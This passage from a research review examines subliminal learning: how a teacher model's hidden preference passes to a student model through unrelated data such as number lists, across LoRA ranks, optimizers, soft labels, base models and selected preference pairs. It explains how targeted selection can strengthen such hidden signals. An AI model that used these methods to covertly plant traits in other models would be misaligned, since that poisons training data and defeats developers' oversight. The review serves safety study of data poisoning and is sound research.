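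Transfer improved with more data. Feng generated new datasets of up to a million number lists from teachers that loved cats, owls or dogs. At 250,000 lists, students at every LoRA rank acquired the owl and dog preferences. Full fine-tuning still lagged at that size and caught up only as the dataset grew towards a million. Feng found the same pattern when asking students for a favourite animal, asking them for a short story, and counting mentions of the animal in their answers to everyday requests about topics such as budgeting and remote work.

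Feng compared these students with the model before fine-tuning, not with control students, but side effects of training on numbers are unlikely to explain the transfer. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained a control student from the same Qwen model on an unbiased teacher's numbers. The control student named cats in 2.9 per cent of answers, compared with 3.1 per cent before training and 91.1 per cent for the student of a teacher with a preference for cats.

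It is still unclear why training more weights should require more data. In the vision-language experiments of Hatami and colleagues, rank-8 adapters on a model of 3.8 billion weights contained about 15 million trainable numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the total, and the same adapters at rank 256 would contain 32 times as many. A student with many trainable weights can fit 10,000 lists in many ways, including by memorising them, and most of those ways have nothing to do with cats, while a low-rank student has fewer options. Nief and colleagues found that when a preference did transfer at ranks below 64, the single strongest direction in the LoRA correction was enough to recover most of it. So a small LoRA may learn the cat direction early because it has few alternatives, while a larger one may learn it only when there is too much data to fit in other ways. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't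 easily explain Feng's finding that higher ranks can help when training on preference pairs.

### New examples or more training steps

A larger dataset usually means more training steps as well as more examples. To separate the two, Feng trained students on the same 10,000 cat lists for up to 40 passes and compared them with students that made two passes over 25,800 lists.

The long runs processed 400,000 lists, or about 6,100 steps at Feng's batch size of 66. The short runs processed 51,600 lists in about 780 steps. Despite nearly eight times as much training, the students that saw repeated data acquired less of the preference, and the gap widened with rank. Repetition still lifted the high ranks well above the baseline, but new lists helped much more. Feng tried only three learning rates per rank in this test, so a better-tuned long run might narrow the gap, though the gap is large.

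Feng suggests that repeated lists are less effective because they add no new divergence tokens. This would explain why variety helps, but not why training at low ranks needs so little of it.

Datasets of the same size can also differ in variety. The 10,000 and 25,800 lists both came from a collection that Blank and colleagues had released, and Feng noticed that the code behind it reused one random seed for every request. As a result, the first number in each reply had an entropy of only 6.7 bits, about the same as an even choice among 104 numbers. In Feng's own datasets, the entropy was 9.6 bits, equivalent to about 776 numbers. The step from 25,800 lists to 250,000 therefore increased the variety of the data as well as its size, and some of the improvement may come from the added variety. This doesn't affect the comparison between 40 passes and two, because both of its datasets had the same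 flaw.

Hatami and colleagues measured the effect of dataset size in their vision-language experiment with the panda preference. They trained pairs of biased and control students on 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,000 examples, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. The difference between biased and control students grew with each increase in dataset size, from 3.17 percentage points at 512 examples to 9.92 at 8,000.

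In this experiment, larger datasets also meant more training steps. Each student made ten passes over its data in batches of 16, so the smallest dataset gave 320 steps and the largest gave 5,000. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the increase in transfer came from the additional examples. When Hatami and colleagues repeated the test with an otter, a dolphin and a wolf, each in a different model, transfer did not rise steadily with the amount of data.

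Their theory allows both outcomes, because nothing guarantees that the next thousand examples will push the student towards the teacher as effectively as the last thousand did.

### Which prompts the teacher answers

Variety in the prompts may matter as much as variety in the replies. Li and colleagues kept the fine-tuning procedure fixed and changed only what they asked a cat-loving Qwen teacher to respond to. Students then named cats at very different rates:

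| Prompts given to the teacher | Students' answers naming cats (%) |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 90.8 |
| Random gibberish | 63.1 |
| Medical questions | 34.3 |
| Unbiased baseline | 3.2 |

They explain the ranking by how much the training prompts and the test questions depend on the same weights. In the simplified one-step argument for transfer, training changes the weights by $\delta = \eta\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta$, where $J$ belongs to the training prompts. Let $J_q$ be the corresponding matrix for questions about animals. The step then changes the answers to those questions by

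$$J_q\,\delta = \eta\varepsilon\,(J_q J^\top)(J\Delta)$$

The factor $J\Delta$ is the difference between teacher and base model on the training prompts. The factor $J_qJ^\top$, a version of the neural tangent kernel, measures the overlap between the weights that matter for the prompts and those that matter for the questions. If the overlap is zero, training on the prompts leaves the answers about animals unchanged, however biased the teacher is. Li and colleagues argue that medical questions activate a narrow set of the model's features, so the overlap is small, whereas random inputs, which they call "broadband probes", activate many.

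The evidence for this is better in the small digit-recognition network than in Qwen. There, students that matched the teacher's extra outputs on random noise learned to recognise digits better than students that did so on real images of digits, and constant images worked worse than either. In the language-model results, gibberish passed on the preference less well than lists of numbers did, although it should exercise at least as many features. The medical result also has a simpler possible explanation. The teacher has little choice of words when answering a medical question correctly but can choose random numbers almost freely, so its preference has more chances to affect the numbers.

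Number sequences are close to the best case for transfer. Most commercial fine-tuning data looks more like the medical questions, so the medical results are more useful for practical estimates. A preference still transferred through the medical data at more than ten times the baseline rate.

### Training on preference pairs

Feng also tested DPO. For each number prompt, the chosen response was a list from the teacher with the preference, and the rejected response was a list from the base model. Students at every rank stayed near the baseline with about 26,000 pairs, but the preference transferred at every rank with about 250,000.

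Supervised fine-tuning at low rank had worked with 10,000 lists, so DPO needed noticeably more data in this setting. Part of the reason may be noise from the rejected responses, which are the base model's own lists. At the start of training, these lists push the student in no particular direction on average, so they add random variation but no signal. If the pushes vary independently, this doubles the variance, so DPO would need twice as many examples for an equally clear signal. But twice 10,000 is still less than 26,000, so something else must also be increasing the data DPO needs.

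Feng's most puzzling result came from ordinary preference pairs chosen by logit-linear selection. Feng kept the 5 per cent of a large collection that scored highest for a prompt about owls, then used them to train OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, by DPO. With the learning rate again tuned at each rank, transfer rose with rank, whereas it had fallen with rank in supervised fine-tuning on number sequences. The reversal appeared in short stories and answers to everyday requests, but not when Feng asked the model for its favourite animal in one word.

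The two settings differ in the student model, the animal, the training objective and the data, so it's hard to say which difference reverses the trend. Feng offers no explanation. Selected pairs are real questions and answers, and learning to favour one answer over another may require a more complicated change than a low-rank correction can express. Until someone varies these factors one at a time, the rule that small LoRAs need less data should be limited to number sequences.

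### Learning from probabilities

Transfer needs much less data when students train on soft labels. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred distinct texts, each reused several times, produced about 90 per cent of the transfer that 20,000 distinct texts did. Students trained on soft labels also needed fewer training steps than those trained on sampled numbers.

The number of texts understates how much information the student gets. In the main experiments, the student trained on its own continuations of up to 128 tokens, so 300 texts could contain 38,400 positions. At each position, the teacher gave a probability for each of about 50,000 vocabulary tokens. A sampled list of numbers, by contrast, gives the student only one token per position, so it has to infer the teacher's preferences from many samples.

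Transfer can weaken when students train on more of the teacher's distribution. When Tang and colleagues trained students only on the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, a preference for bears transferred most strongly with 5 to 30 tokens and less strongly with the full vocabulary. With a single token, students became so much worse at handling ordinary text that the researchers excluded those runs.

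This efficiency comes partly from a less hidden signal, since the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names. A few hundred texts is therefore a poor estimate of how many lists of numbers transfer would need. The figure is more relevant to the risk in distillation, where developers train one model directly on another's probabilities.

Li and colleagues trained students on an even more direct signal, the teacher's internal activity. Each student learned to match the hidden state of a cat-loving Qwen teacher on only a random selection of its 3,584 dimensions. With 500 dimensions, the student named cats about 88 per cent of the time, close to the teacher's 90.1 per cent. With two to five dimensions, the rate was still 50 to 63 per cent, but with one it fell to about 6 per cent. The preference is evidently spread widely enough through the hidden state that almost any small sample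 of dimensions is enough to transfer it.

### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA or of the optimizer?

Subliminal learning does not require LoRA, so Nief and colleagues' conclusion that it is "a LoRA artifact" is wrong as a general claim. Feng produced transfer under full fine-tuning in the same Qwen model by adding data, and Tang and colleagues did so in Pythia-160M, also with full fine-tuning. Pythia-160M has less than a fortieth of Qwen's weights, so that result alone would not show what happens in larger models, but the two results together leave little doubt.

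An experiment by Blank and colleagues had already suggested the same. They trained students of teachers steered by vectors for traits such as talking like a pirate, as well as students of prompted teachers. Under full fine-tuning, the students of steered teachers picked up the traits, though less strongly than with LoRA. The steering experiments used 100,000 number sequences per vector, ten times as many as the experiments with prompted teachers. The steering was also strong, so the amount of data may not fully explain the difference, but the result is what one would expect if full fine-tuning had failed elsewhere because there was too little signal.

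Only part of the original claim holds up, but a small LoRA does make transfer through number sequences much easier when data is scarce. This matters in practice because fine-tuning datasets often have thousands of examples rather than millions, and LoRA is the usual method. Adapter placement also matters. When Hatami and colleagues put adapters only in the first language layer of their vision-language model, the panda effect fell from +9.92 points to −2.58, even though earlier work on text models had suggested that adapting the first layer might be enough.

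The argument about optimizers is less settled. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so a weight with a gradient a thousand times larger moves a thousand times further. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam and AdamW divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, which makes the steps more similar in size across weights.

Blank and colleagues report that SGD failed to pass on the cat preference to Qwen students. To check whether SGD had simply learned less, they adjusted the learning rates until SGD and Adam reached similar training losses. Still, only the students trained with Adam acquired the preference. They attribute this to a few LoRA weights whose gradients are so large that they dominate the SGD update, outweighing a small, consistent component of the gradient on the teacher's numbers that lies along the teacher's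 steering vector.

A further test supports this explanation but weakens the claim that adaptive optimizers are necessary. Blank and colleagues froze the tenth of the weights that Adam scales by the smallest factor, which are those with outsized gradients, and applied one common scaling to the rest. The preference still transferred. This setup is close to running plain SGD on nine-tenths of the weights, so transfer doesn't require adaptive steps when the weights with outsized gradients are frozen.

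Other groups got transfer with SGD without removing anything. Nief and colleagues found about as much transfer with SGD as with AdamW, and also with Muon, a newer optimizer. Tang and colleagues got transfer with SGD in Pythia, provided the learning rate was much higher than for Adam. They also got transfer when they combined SGD with full fine-tuning, so it requires neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer.

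The two papers disagree about Qwen. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the SGD result of Nief and colleagues, even using the original settings. A badly chosen learning rate may explain the failure, since the best rate for SGD is far from the best rate for Adam, although the runs with matched losses weaken that explanation. Adaptive optimizers clearly make transfer more reliable, but we don't yet know whether SGD produces transfer on Qwen under ordinary conditions.

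### Why there is no minimum dataset size

The amount of transfer can differ between studies that use the same model, animal, LoRA rank and number of examples. With rank-8 LoRA and 10,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher, Nief and colleagues raised Qwen's rate of naming cats from 9.5 to 39.0 per cent. Blank and colleagues raised it from 2.0 to 67.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 49.0 to 86.4 over six runs. Blank and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 32 instead of 8, which makes the LoRA correction four times as large for the same $A$ and $B$, but they also used half the learning rate and made two passes over the data instead of three.

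The system prompt can matter even more. When Nief and colleagues trained and tested rank-8 students under Qwen's default system prompt, the students named wolves in 20.8 per cent of answers. When both training and testing used a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, the figure was 97.9 per cent. Testing under a different prompt from the one used in training could hide the effect. Rank-64 students trained on an owl teacher's numbers under the default prompt named owls in 21.4 per cent of answers under that prompt, but in only 1.0 per cent when the system prompt was empty. An experimenter who tested only with the empty prompt would have concluded that 10,000 examples were too few.

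Transfer also depends on how the teacher picks its numbers. With 8,000 examples, the panda preference in the vision-language model transferred by 9.92 points when the teacher always wrote its most likely number, and by 1.58 when it sampled at random. In Qwen, Nief and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely token worked best for cats, but more random sampling worked better for eagles. They also found that results varied more between datasets generated with different random seeds than between training runs on the same dataset, so two sets of 10,000 lists from the same teacher can produce different amounts of transfer.

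Transfer also depends on how the teacher acquired its preference, so a developer can't infer the required amount of data from the strength of that preference. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on 400 questions and answers about loving cats, instead of prompting it, its student reached only 19.2 per cent after nine passes over the data. In soft-label experiments, Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that mentioned the animal's popularity in passing. Moving those mentions from the end of each document to the start left the teachers' preference about as strong but greatly reduced transfer. Writing the mentions in the first person strengthened the teachers' preference and also reduced transfer.

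Such differences can have a very large effect on dataset size. In the earlier illustration of how weak pushes add up, the ratio of signal to noise after $n$ examples was $0.02\sqrt{n}$. With an average push of $s$ in place of 0.02, the number of examples needed for a ratio of 2 is

$$n = \left(\frac{2}{s}\right)^2$$

An average push of 0.1 requires 400 examples, 0.02 requires 10,000, and 0.002 requires a million. These values are illustrative, but they cover about the same range as the experiments, from a few hundred texts with soft labels to nearly a million lists under full fine-tuning. A fifty-fold difference in the average push produces a 2,500-fold difference in the data required. The teacher, the prompts, the rank, the optimizer and the type of label can all change the average push. If it is zero or negative, no number of examples will be enough.

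The minimum amount of data also depends on how strict the test for transfer is. In one of Feng's full fine-tuning runs on 500,000 lists, the probability of "cat" was already rising during the first thousand steps, while the sampled answers still showed no sign of transfer.

The size of a dataset is therefore weak evidence of safety. A small dataset may be enough for transfer if the student trains on probabilities or through a small LoRA. A test that finds no transfer at 10,000 examples is also weak evidence that none will occur at 250,000, especially at high rank or under full fine-tuning. In those settings, Feng's students went from no detectable preference to a clear one with only more lists of numbers and a suitable learning rate.

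## Must teacher and student start from the same base model?

Teacher and student do not need to share a base model, but transfer through number sequences is usually much stronger when they do. The original paper on subliminal learning concluded that a shared base model was required. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, from November 2026, still says that a student can inherit a trait from unrelated data as long as both models share a base. A month earlier, Tang and colleagues had reported transfer between models that differed in initialisation (the random weights from which pretraining starts), pretraining data, size and architecture.

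### Why a shared base model seemed necessary

The claim that teacher and student must start from the same base model began with failed experiments. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original work, a preference for owls did not pass from a GPT-4.1 teacher to a Qwen student. The small digit-recognition network gave a similar result. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original work achieved transfer between different architectures only after first training the student to imitate the teacher.

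Theory supplied a reason. The argument that training on a teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher's weights assumes that both start from the same weights. To see what changes without that assumption, take the one-step version again. Fine-tuning moves the teacher's weights a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction $\Delta$, which changes its outputs on number prompts by $\varepsilon J_T\Delta$. A student with another base model responds to changes in its weights in its own way, described by $J_S$ for number prompts and $J_q$ for questions about animals. One gradient step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's answers about animals by

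$$\eta\,\big(J_q J_S^\top\big)\big(\varepsilon J_T\Delta\big)$$

plus a term for the ordinary differences between the two base models. A control student trained on the unaltered teacher's numbers picks up that extra term too, so the expression above is the transfer.

When the two models start out identical, the step is sure to go at least partly in the teacher's direction. When they differ, the teacher's direction has no particular meaning among the student's weights, and the expression can be positive, negative or close to zero. So a shared starting point is enough to align the two models under suitable conditions, but the theory doesn't rule out transfer without one.

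Blank and colleagues offered a different reason for the failures, based on steering vectors. They extracted vectors for ten traits (four animals and six emotions) from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, then tested whether adding a model's own vector helped it predict text that either model had written under the trait prompt. The vectors helped most reliably on the model's own text. OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written. When the two models were versions of OLMo-3-7B, the vectors helped in every combination.

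This fits the idea that each model leaves its own trace in its numbers, but the test involved only one pair of unrelated models, and it measured prediction instead of training students across models. OLMo's vectors also did not help with Qwen text that expressed the trait openly. They should have helped there if they captured a meaning that both models share, so the failure on numbers may partly reflect a weak measurement.

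*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* found that shared random noise in the weights strengthens transfer, which also suggests that a shared base model helps. If accidental details of the weights carry much of the signal, two separately pretrained models would share few of them.

Feng and colleagues did find weak transfer between different base models through number sequences, and they report that Schrodi and colleagues found it too. But models such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen differ in almost every respect, so neither a failure nor a weak success shows which difference matters.

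### Changing one difference at a time

Tang and colleagues separated the differences by using research models with known pretraining histories. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, which has 160 million weights, and PolyPythia, a set of retrained versions of it. Some of these versions have the same initialisation as the original but were trained on the data in a different order, while others differ in both initialisation and data order.

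The PolyPythia release also includes three models that were supposed to differ from the original only in initialisation. Tang and colleagues inspected the saved weights and found that the three models began with different random weights, but these had been replaced with the original model's by the first training step. The group therefore pretrained two new models with different initialisations and the original data order. They also retrained the original on the same equipment for comparison.

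To vary the pretraining corpus, they used OLMo models with about a billion weights, each pretrained on one of three text collections (Dolma, DCLM or C4). To vary size, they used Pythia-410M, which has more and wider layers than Pythia-160M and so cannot share its initialisation. Pythia and OLMo have different architectures but similar tokenizers.

The teachers learned their preference by completing sentences such as "My favorite animal is the". Each student then trained on 10,000 of its teacher's number sequences. Tang and colleagues usually used ten teachers for each pair of base models and trained students under 30 to 56 combinations of settings, with a control student for each combination. They measured the probability that each student gave to the teacher's animal on 50 new sentences.

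The table shows how many students had a higher probability than the best control student for the same pair of models and animal. The gains are for those students only, and each is measured against the control with the same settings.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain of those students (points) | 95th percentile of their gains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
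| Same model | 97 | 35.3 | 86.1 |
| Same initialisation, different data order | 47 | 6.0 | 34.9 |
| Different initialisation, same data order | 16 | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Different initialisation and data order | 19 | 0.8 | 9.4 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Same model | 86 | 9.6 | 30.2 |
| Same initialisation, different corpus | 37 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Different initialisation, same corpus | 48 | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| Different initialisation and corpus | 37 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
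| **Across sizes and architectures** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14 | 2.5 | 7.6 |

### Transfer can exist without being large

Every row of the table shows transfer, meaning that more students beat all their controls than chance would allow. Among the Pythia models that share neither initialisation nor data order, for example, 5,010 of the 26,879 students beat every control. If the teacher's preference made no difference, fewer than about 590 should have done so, based on the 95th percentile of 20,000 random reshufflings of the labels. No reshuffling produced as many as 5,010. The table is enough to reject the claim that transfer requires a shared initialisation, data order, corpus, size or architecture.

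The typical effect was still small. Of these 26,879 students, 81 per cent did not beat their best control, and half of those that did gained less than a percentage point. For the dog preference, average transfer across all settings was about 45 points higher when teacher and student were the same model. A few students with a different base model from their teacher changed a lot, and one gained 61 points. Someone who trained a single student with ordinary settings would probably see little transfer across models, but might well find a strong effect by searching through many settings.

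The rows are not all directly comparable. The 2.5-point gain between Pythia and OLMo covers only the dog preference, while the 0.8-point gain between Pythia models that share neither initialisation nor data order combines dogs with cats, lions and pigs, whose gains were much smaller. For dogs alone, the Pythia median was 5.6 points, so changing the architecture did not make transfer stronger.

A shared initialisation clearly helped in Pythia. The preference for dogs rose 7 to 8 points more, on average, in students that shared only their initialisation with the teacher than in students with a different initialisation. Sharing only the data order gave no detectable advantage. In OLMo, a shared initialisation made no significant difference, but that comparison used few pairs of models and could have missed a modest effect. Three of the 15 OLMo pairs with different base models showed no significant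 transfer, and in all three the teacher came from a model pretrained on Dolma.

Repeating the same training procedure does not reliably produce the same base model. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with the original initialisation, data order and version of the training software, but on eight graphics processors instead of 32. This changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can accumulate over 143,000 steps. Transfer between the retrained model and the original was only about as strong as between models that had seen their data in different orders. Transfer therefore benefits most when teacher and student begin fine-tuning from the same final weights, and a shared initialisation is only a partial substitute.

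Comparisons between models also depend on when training stops. In Pythia, average transfer within the same model peaked after 3 to 10 passes over the data and was lower after 20, while average transfer between different models was still rising at 20. In 72 comparisons, Tang and colleagues kept the teacher's numbers fixed and changed only the student's base model. In 70 of them, the student from the teacher's own base model showed more transfer at every point they measured. In the other two, a student from another base model overtook it late in training.

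The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came from long training that also damaged the students' ability to predict ordinary text. Tang and colleagues caution that practical fine-tuning may produce effects of a different size. In OLMo, however, the same kind of training barely harmed the model, and preferences still transferred. Transfer between models was also specific to the animal the teacher preferred. In two cases where the dog preference transferred strongly enough to check, by 3 to 4 points on average, none of the nine other animals gained more than 0.1 points.

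A more serious limitation is that these models are small and not tuned for conversation. Larger conversational models might transfer preferences to each other more easily or less easily, and the Pythia and OLMo results don't show which. The preferences were also simple, although tree and colour preferences also transferred between models.

### Learning from another model's probabilities

With soft labels, a shared base model seems to matter much less. Tang and colleagues used each of ten versions of Pythia-160M as a teacher for itself and the other nine. In all 100 combinations, for both a bear and a lion preference, the student gave the animal a higher probability than its control did. Students that shared a base model with their teacher had no consistent advantage.

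The group then repeated the bear experiment with larger models and other families. They used Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, an OLMo model from the chip maker AMD, and two small Qwen models from successive generations. Of the 30 pairs with different base models, 26 showed average transfer of at least 2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval above zero. In the other four pairs, the student was Pythia-160M and the teacher had a billion weights or more.

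In 13 of the 30 pairs with different base models, the student acquired more of the preference than it did from a teacher built on its own base model. The advantage was about 30 points when AMD's model taught Pythia-410M or Pythia-1B. A stronger preference in the teacher doesn't fully explain this, because in five of the 13 pairs the teacher had a weaker preference than the one built on the student's own base model.

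However, these experiments are weaker evidence about hidden signals than the number-sequence experiments, because the teacher's probabilities include the probability of "bear", a word that means much the same to any model that has learned English. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the training objective, some transfer remained when teacher and student were both Pythia-160M, but almost none remained when Pythia-160M taught Pythia-410M. This result comes from a single pair of models, but it suggests that soft labels transfer preferences between different models mainly because the signal is partly explicit.

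The method also requires both models to use the same number for the same token, because otherwise the teacher can't score the student's text. Tang and colleagues therefore chose model families with compatible tokenizers and trained only on tokens the models shared, so the result does not extend to pairs such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

The meaning of ordinary-looking text can also help preferences transfer. Feng and colleagues note that sentiment has passed between model families through such text, and carefully selected preference pairs have had a similar effect.

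### What has to match instead

If a model can pass on a preference to another model with different weights, something else about the two must be compatible. Brockers and colleagues looked for what that was in the digit-recognition network, where they could change each part separately.

The network first turns an input into an internal representation $z$, which was a list of 256 numbers in their standard version. One matrix, $\Omega_C$, turns $z$ into scores for the ten digits. Another, $\Omega_A$, turns it into the additional outputs, which are all that the student learns to match. For each image of random noise that it receives, the student tries to achieve

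$$\Omega_A z_S = \Omega_A z_T$$

where $z_S$ and $z_T$ are the student's and teacher's representations. Suppose that both networks have the same $\Omega_A$. If there are enough independent additional outputs, the equation holds only when $z_S = z_T$. The student then represents images as the teacher does, and a matching $\Omega_C$ will read the right digits from that representation. Nothing in this reasoning requires the layers that compute $z$ to start from the same weights, or even to have the same structure. With fewer additional outputs, each noise image fixes only part of $z$, and the student needs many images to make up for it.

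The experiments mostly agreed. When Brockers and colleagues gave the student new random weights in its hidden layers, it learned less efficiently but still recognised digits well above chance, provided it had enough additional outputs. Transfer also survived when the student had one layer more or fewer than the teacher, or was a convolutional network, which scans an image in small patches. New random weights in $\Omega_A$ suppressed most of the effect, because the student learned a distorted version of the teacher's representation. New random weights in $\Omega_C$ removed the effect completely. The student may still have learned the right representation, but it had no way to turn it into digits.

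Transfer could also fail when the teacher and student started out identical. As Brockers and colleagues widened the representation from a few numbers to thousands, the student's accuracy first rose and then collapsed, while the teacher's stayed high. In very wide networks, the student's $\Omega_A$ drifted from its starting point during training, mostly because of random noise in the gradients, so it no longer matched the teacher's. A shared initialisation was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer in these networks.

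The student's capacity also mattered. A student with a much narrower first layer than the teacher's could not reproduce the teacher's representation, while one with a much wider first layer fitted the noise images it was trained on but failed to generalise. When the task was made harder by adding more kinds of handwritten characters to distinguish, the student's accuracy fell much faster than the teacher's.

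In a language model, a single final layer scores all tokens. Brockers and colleagues suggest that the part scoring number tokens could act like $\Omega_A$, and the part scoring animal names like $\Omega_C$. Models from the same family often arrange their tokens in similar ways, so preferences could pass between them even if their hidden layers differ. Brockers and colleagues did not test this in language models, and they leave open what happens between families with different tokenizers.

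The idea fits some of Tang and colleagues' results, but two Pythia models with different initialisations start with different random weights in their final layers. In the digit network, the theory predicts that random hidden layers combined with a random $\Omega_A$ destroy transfer. So if compatible final layers explain the weak transfer between these Pythia models, the compatibility must have developed during pretraining. This is plausible, since both models learned from the same text which numbers and words occur together, but nobody has yet measured whether better-matched final layers give stronger transfer.

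### Good teachers are not always good students

Swapping teacher and student can change the result a great deal. Tang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with two retrained copies of it. One copy passed the dog preference strongly to both other models but received little from either. The original did the opposite. All three had the same initialisation and data order, although the copy that taught strongly was trained with newer software that used a slightly different learning-rate schedule. Similarly, among three OLMo models, the one pretrained on C4 was a comparatively strong teacher of the other two, and the one pretrained on Dolma was a comparatively strong student.

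These roles vary between experiments. The differences were much smaller for cats, lions and pigs than for dogs. With number sequences, transfer between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M was perhaps slightly stronger from the larger model to the smaller one. In the main soft-label experiments, by contrast, Pythia-160M passed the bear preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights about as well as to itself, but learned little from any of them.

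To find out how these abilities develop, Tang and colleagues used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining. They took 13 checkpoints from the second half of Pythia-160M's pretraining, built a teacher from each, and trained a student from each checkpoint on every teacher's numbers. Transfer was weak when both checkpoints were early, and it generally became stronger as either checkpoint got later. Fine-tuning had given the early teachers a nearly perfect preference for dogs, so a weak preference in the teacher cannot explain the weak transfer.

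Some checkpoints worked better as teachers than as students, or the reverse. Numbers from teachers built on the 85,000-step checkpoint produced a larger preference in students built on later checkpoints than in students built on that same checkpoint. Students built on the 85,000-step checkpoint learned little from any teacher.

A simple formula describes most of the results. Give each checkpoint $t$ a score $a_t$ for how well it transmits a preference, and each checkpoint $s$ a score $b_s$ for how readily it acquires one. Then

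$$\text{transfer from } t \text{ to } s \approx a_t\, b_s$$

This product accounted for 85 to 97 per cent of the variation in 13 such experiments with Pythia models, covering four animals. Adding a term that favours checkpoints close together in pretraining raised the range to 95–98 per cent. With this term, the formula also worked well in three of four OLMo pretraining runs, but clearly less well in the fourth.

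Suppose model A has an invented transmission score of 0.8 and acquisition score of 0.3, while model B's scores are 0.5 and 0.6. Transfer from A to B is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, but transfer from B to A is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Transfer from A to itself is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, half of what A passes to B, so a developer who tested A only on its own base model would underestimate how much it could transfer to another. Tang and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of one model at a time, so applying it to separate models is a reasonable extrapolation that still needs testing.

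The soft-label experiments showed the separation more clearly. In all 33 combinations of Pythia models that the group tested, teachers built on the 2,000-step checkpoint passed the bear preference to students from much later checkpoints. Teachers from late checkpoints had a stronger preference but passed almost none of it to a student from the 2,000-step checkpoint. Models became able to acquire the preference between 2,000 and 4,000 steps. In the few experiments that used earlier checkpoints, they became able to transmit it between 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

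Transfer also depends on how the teacher's preference was written into its training documents. For the soft-label teachers, the number of documents that mentioned bears, the position of the mentions and their wording all mattered. Tang and colleagues deleted the mentions from a growing share of about 8,000 documents. Transfer fell steadily, but the teacher's own preference changed little until fewer than a quarter of the documents still mentioned bears.

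Placing the mentions at the start of each document gave the weakest transfer at every corpus size from about 500 documents to 8,000. At about 2,000 documents, it produced a more strongly biased teacher than placing them at the end, yet that teacher passed on less of its bias. Asking a teacher about its favourite animal can therefore mislead us about what its students will learn. All these comparisons used one animal and one small model, so the direction of each effect may not hold elsewhere, as Tang and colleagues point out.

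### What the choice of base model covers

When a student trains on number sequences from a teacher, transfer is usually strongest if both models started fine-tuning from exactly the same weights. This is common because many developers download the same few open models and train them on each other's outputs. Choosing a student from another family should greatly reduce transfer through number sequences, but this isn't guaranteed. It may not help at all when the student trains on the teacher's probabilities.

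Base models also differ in how readily they acquire a teacher's preferences, even when teacher and student share a base model. Hu and colleagues trained students on numbers from prompted teachers and found that two Llama-3 students hardly changed, even with the learning rate tuned to produce the strongest effect. They then used a method that searches for the system prompt that best explains a dataset, and it approximately recovered the teacher's prompt even from data that had failed to change the student. The numbers therefore contained the signal, but the student did not learn it or did not express it. Hu and colleagues suspect that the usual way of applying LoRA is partly responsible, so a different training method might work on a model that seems resistant.

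The student's existing preferences may matter too. Tang and colleagues chose animals that their base models already named fairly often, so that fine-tuning would strengthen a preference the models could already express. Dogs always ranked in the top two of the 46 animals compared. When the teacher and student were Pythia models that shared only an initialisation, the median gain among students that beat every control was 10.4 points for dogs, 2.1 for cats, 1.5 for lions and 0.4 for pigs.

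Tang and colleagues did not separately test whether a student acquires a teacher's preference for an animal more easily when it already likes that animal. The animals also differ in other ways, including how strongly each teacher's preference affects the numbers it generates. Blank and colleagues' steering results suggest that transfer depends on whether the model has a usable internal direction for the animal, which it could have even for an animal it rarely names. Steerability predicted transfer across 16 animals in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B as well as in Qwen.

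Hatami and colleagues found that transfer in their vision-language experiments varied with both the model and the animal. The largest effect in their main comparison was for the panda in a Qwen model with three billion weights. A failure to transfer with one student and one animal is therefore hard to interpret. Researchers could check whether the student was the obstacle by training several base models on the same teacher's data, or whether the signal was too weak by training one base model on data from several teachers.

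## Does it matter whether the signal is targeted or incidental?

Targeting matters because it can make a weak signal much stronger. Fine-tuning depends only on the examples, so a planted signal has the same effect as an identical accidental one. But an experimenter who wants a model to love owls can keep only the examples that most strengthen that preference, and nobody selects examples this way for an accidental signal.

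Much of the evidence that hidden preferences can spread through ordinary text comes from data that someone selected in this way. To judge what that evidence means for unselected data, we need to know how much of the effect comes from the selection.

### Scoring preference pairs

Logit-linear selection (Aden-Ali et al.) needs a trait prompt, such as one about loving owls, and a selector model to score the preference pairs.

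For a question $x$ with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the score under trait prompt $s$ is

$$\Delta = \big[\log P(y_w\mid x,s) - \log P(y_l\mid x,s)\big] - \big[\log P(y_w\mid x) - \log P(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The first bracket measures how strongly the selector prefers the chosen response when the selector is given the trait prompt. The second measures the same preference without the prompt, so the score is how much the prompt adds to it.

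Suppose the question is how to keep houseplants alive during a holiday, and the selector gives the two responses these invented log-probabilities:

| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the owl prompt | −60.0 | −58.0 | −2.0 |
| With the owl prompt | −61.2 | −60.1 | −1.1 |

The score is −1.1 − (−2.0) = 0.9. The owl prompt makes both responses less likely, since neither mentions owls, and the selector still assigns the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. The pair scores well because the prompt lowers the rejected response's probability more. Relative to the rejected response, the chosen one is about 2.5 times as likely as it was without the prompt.

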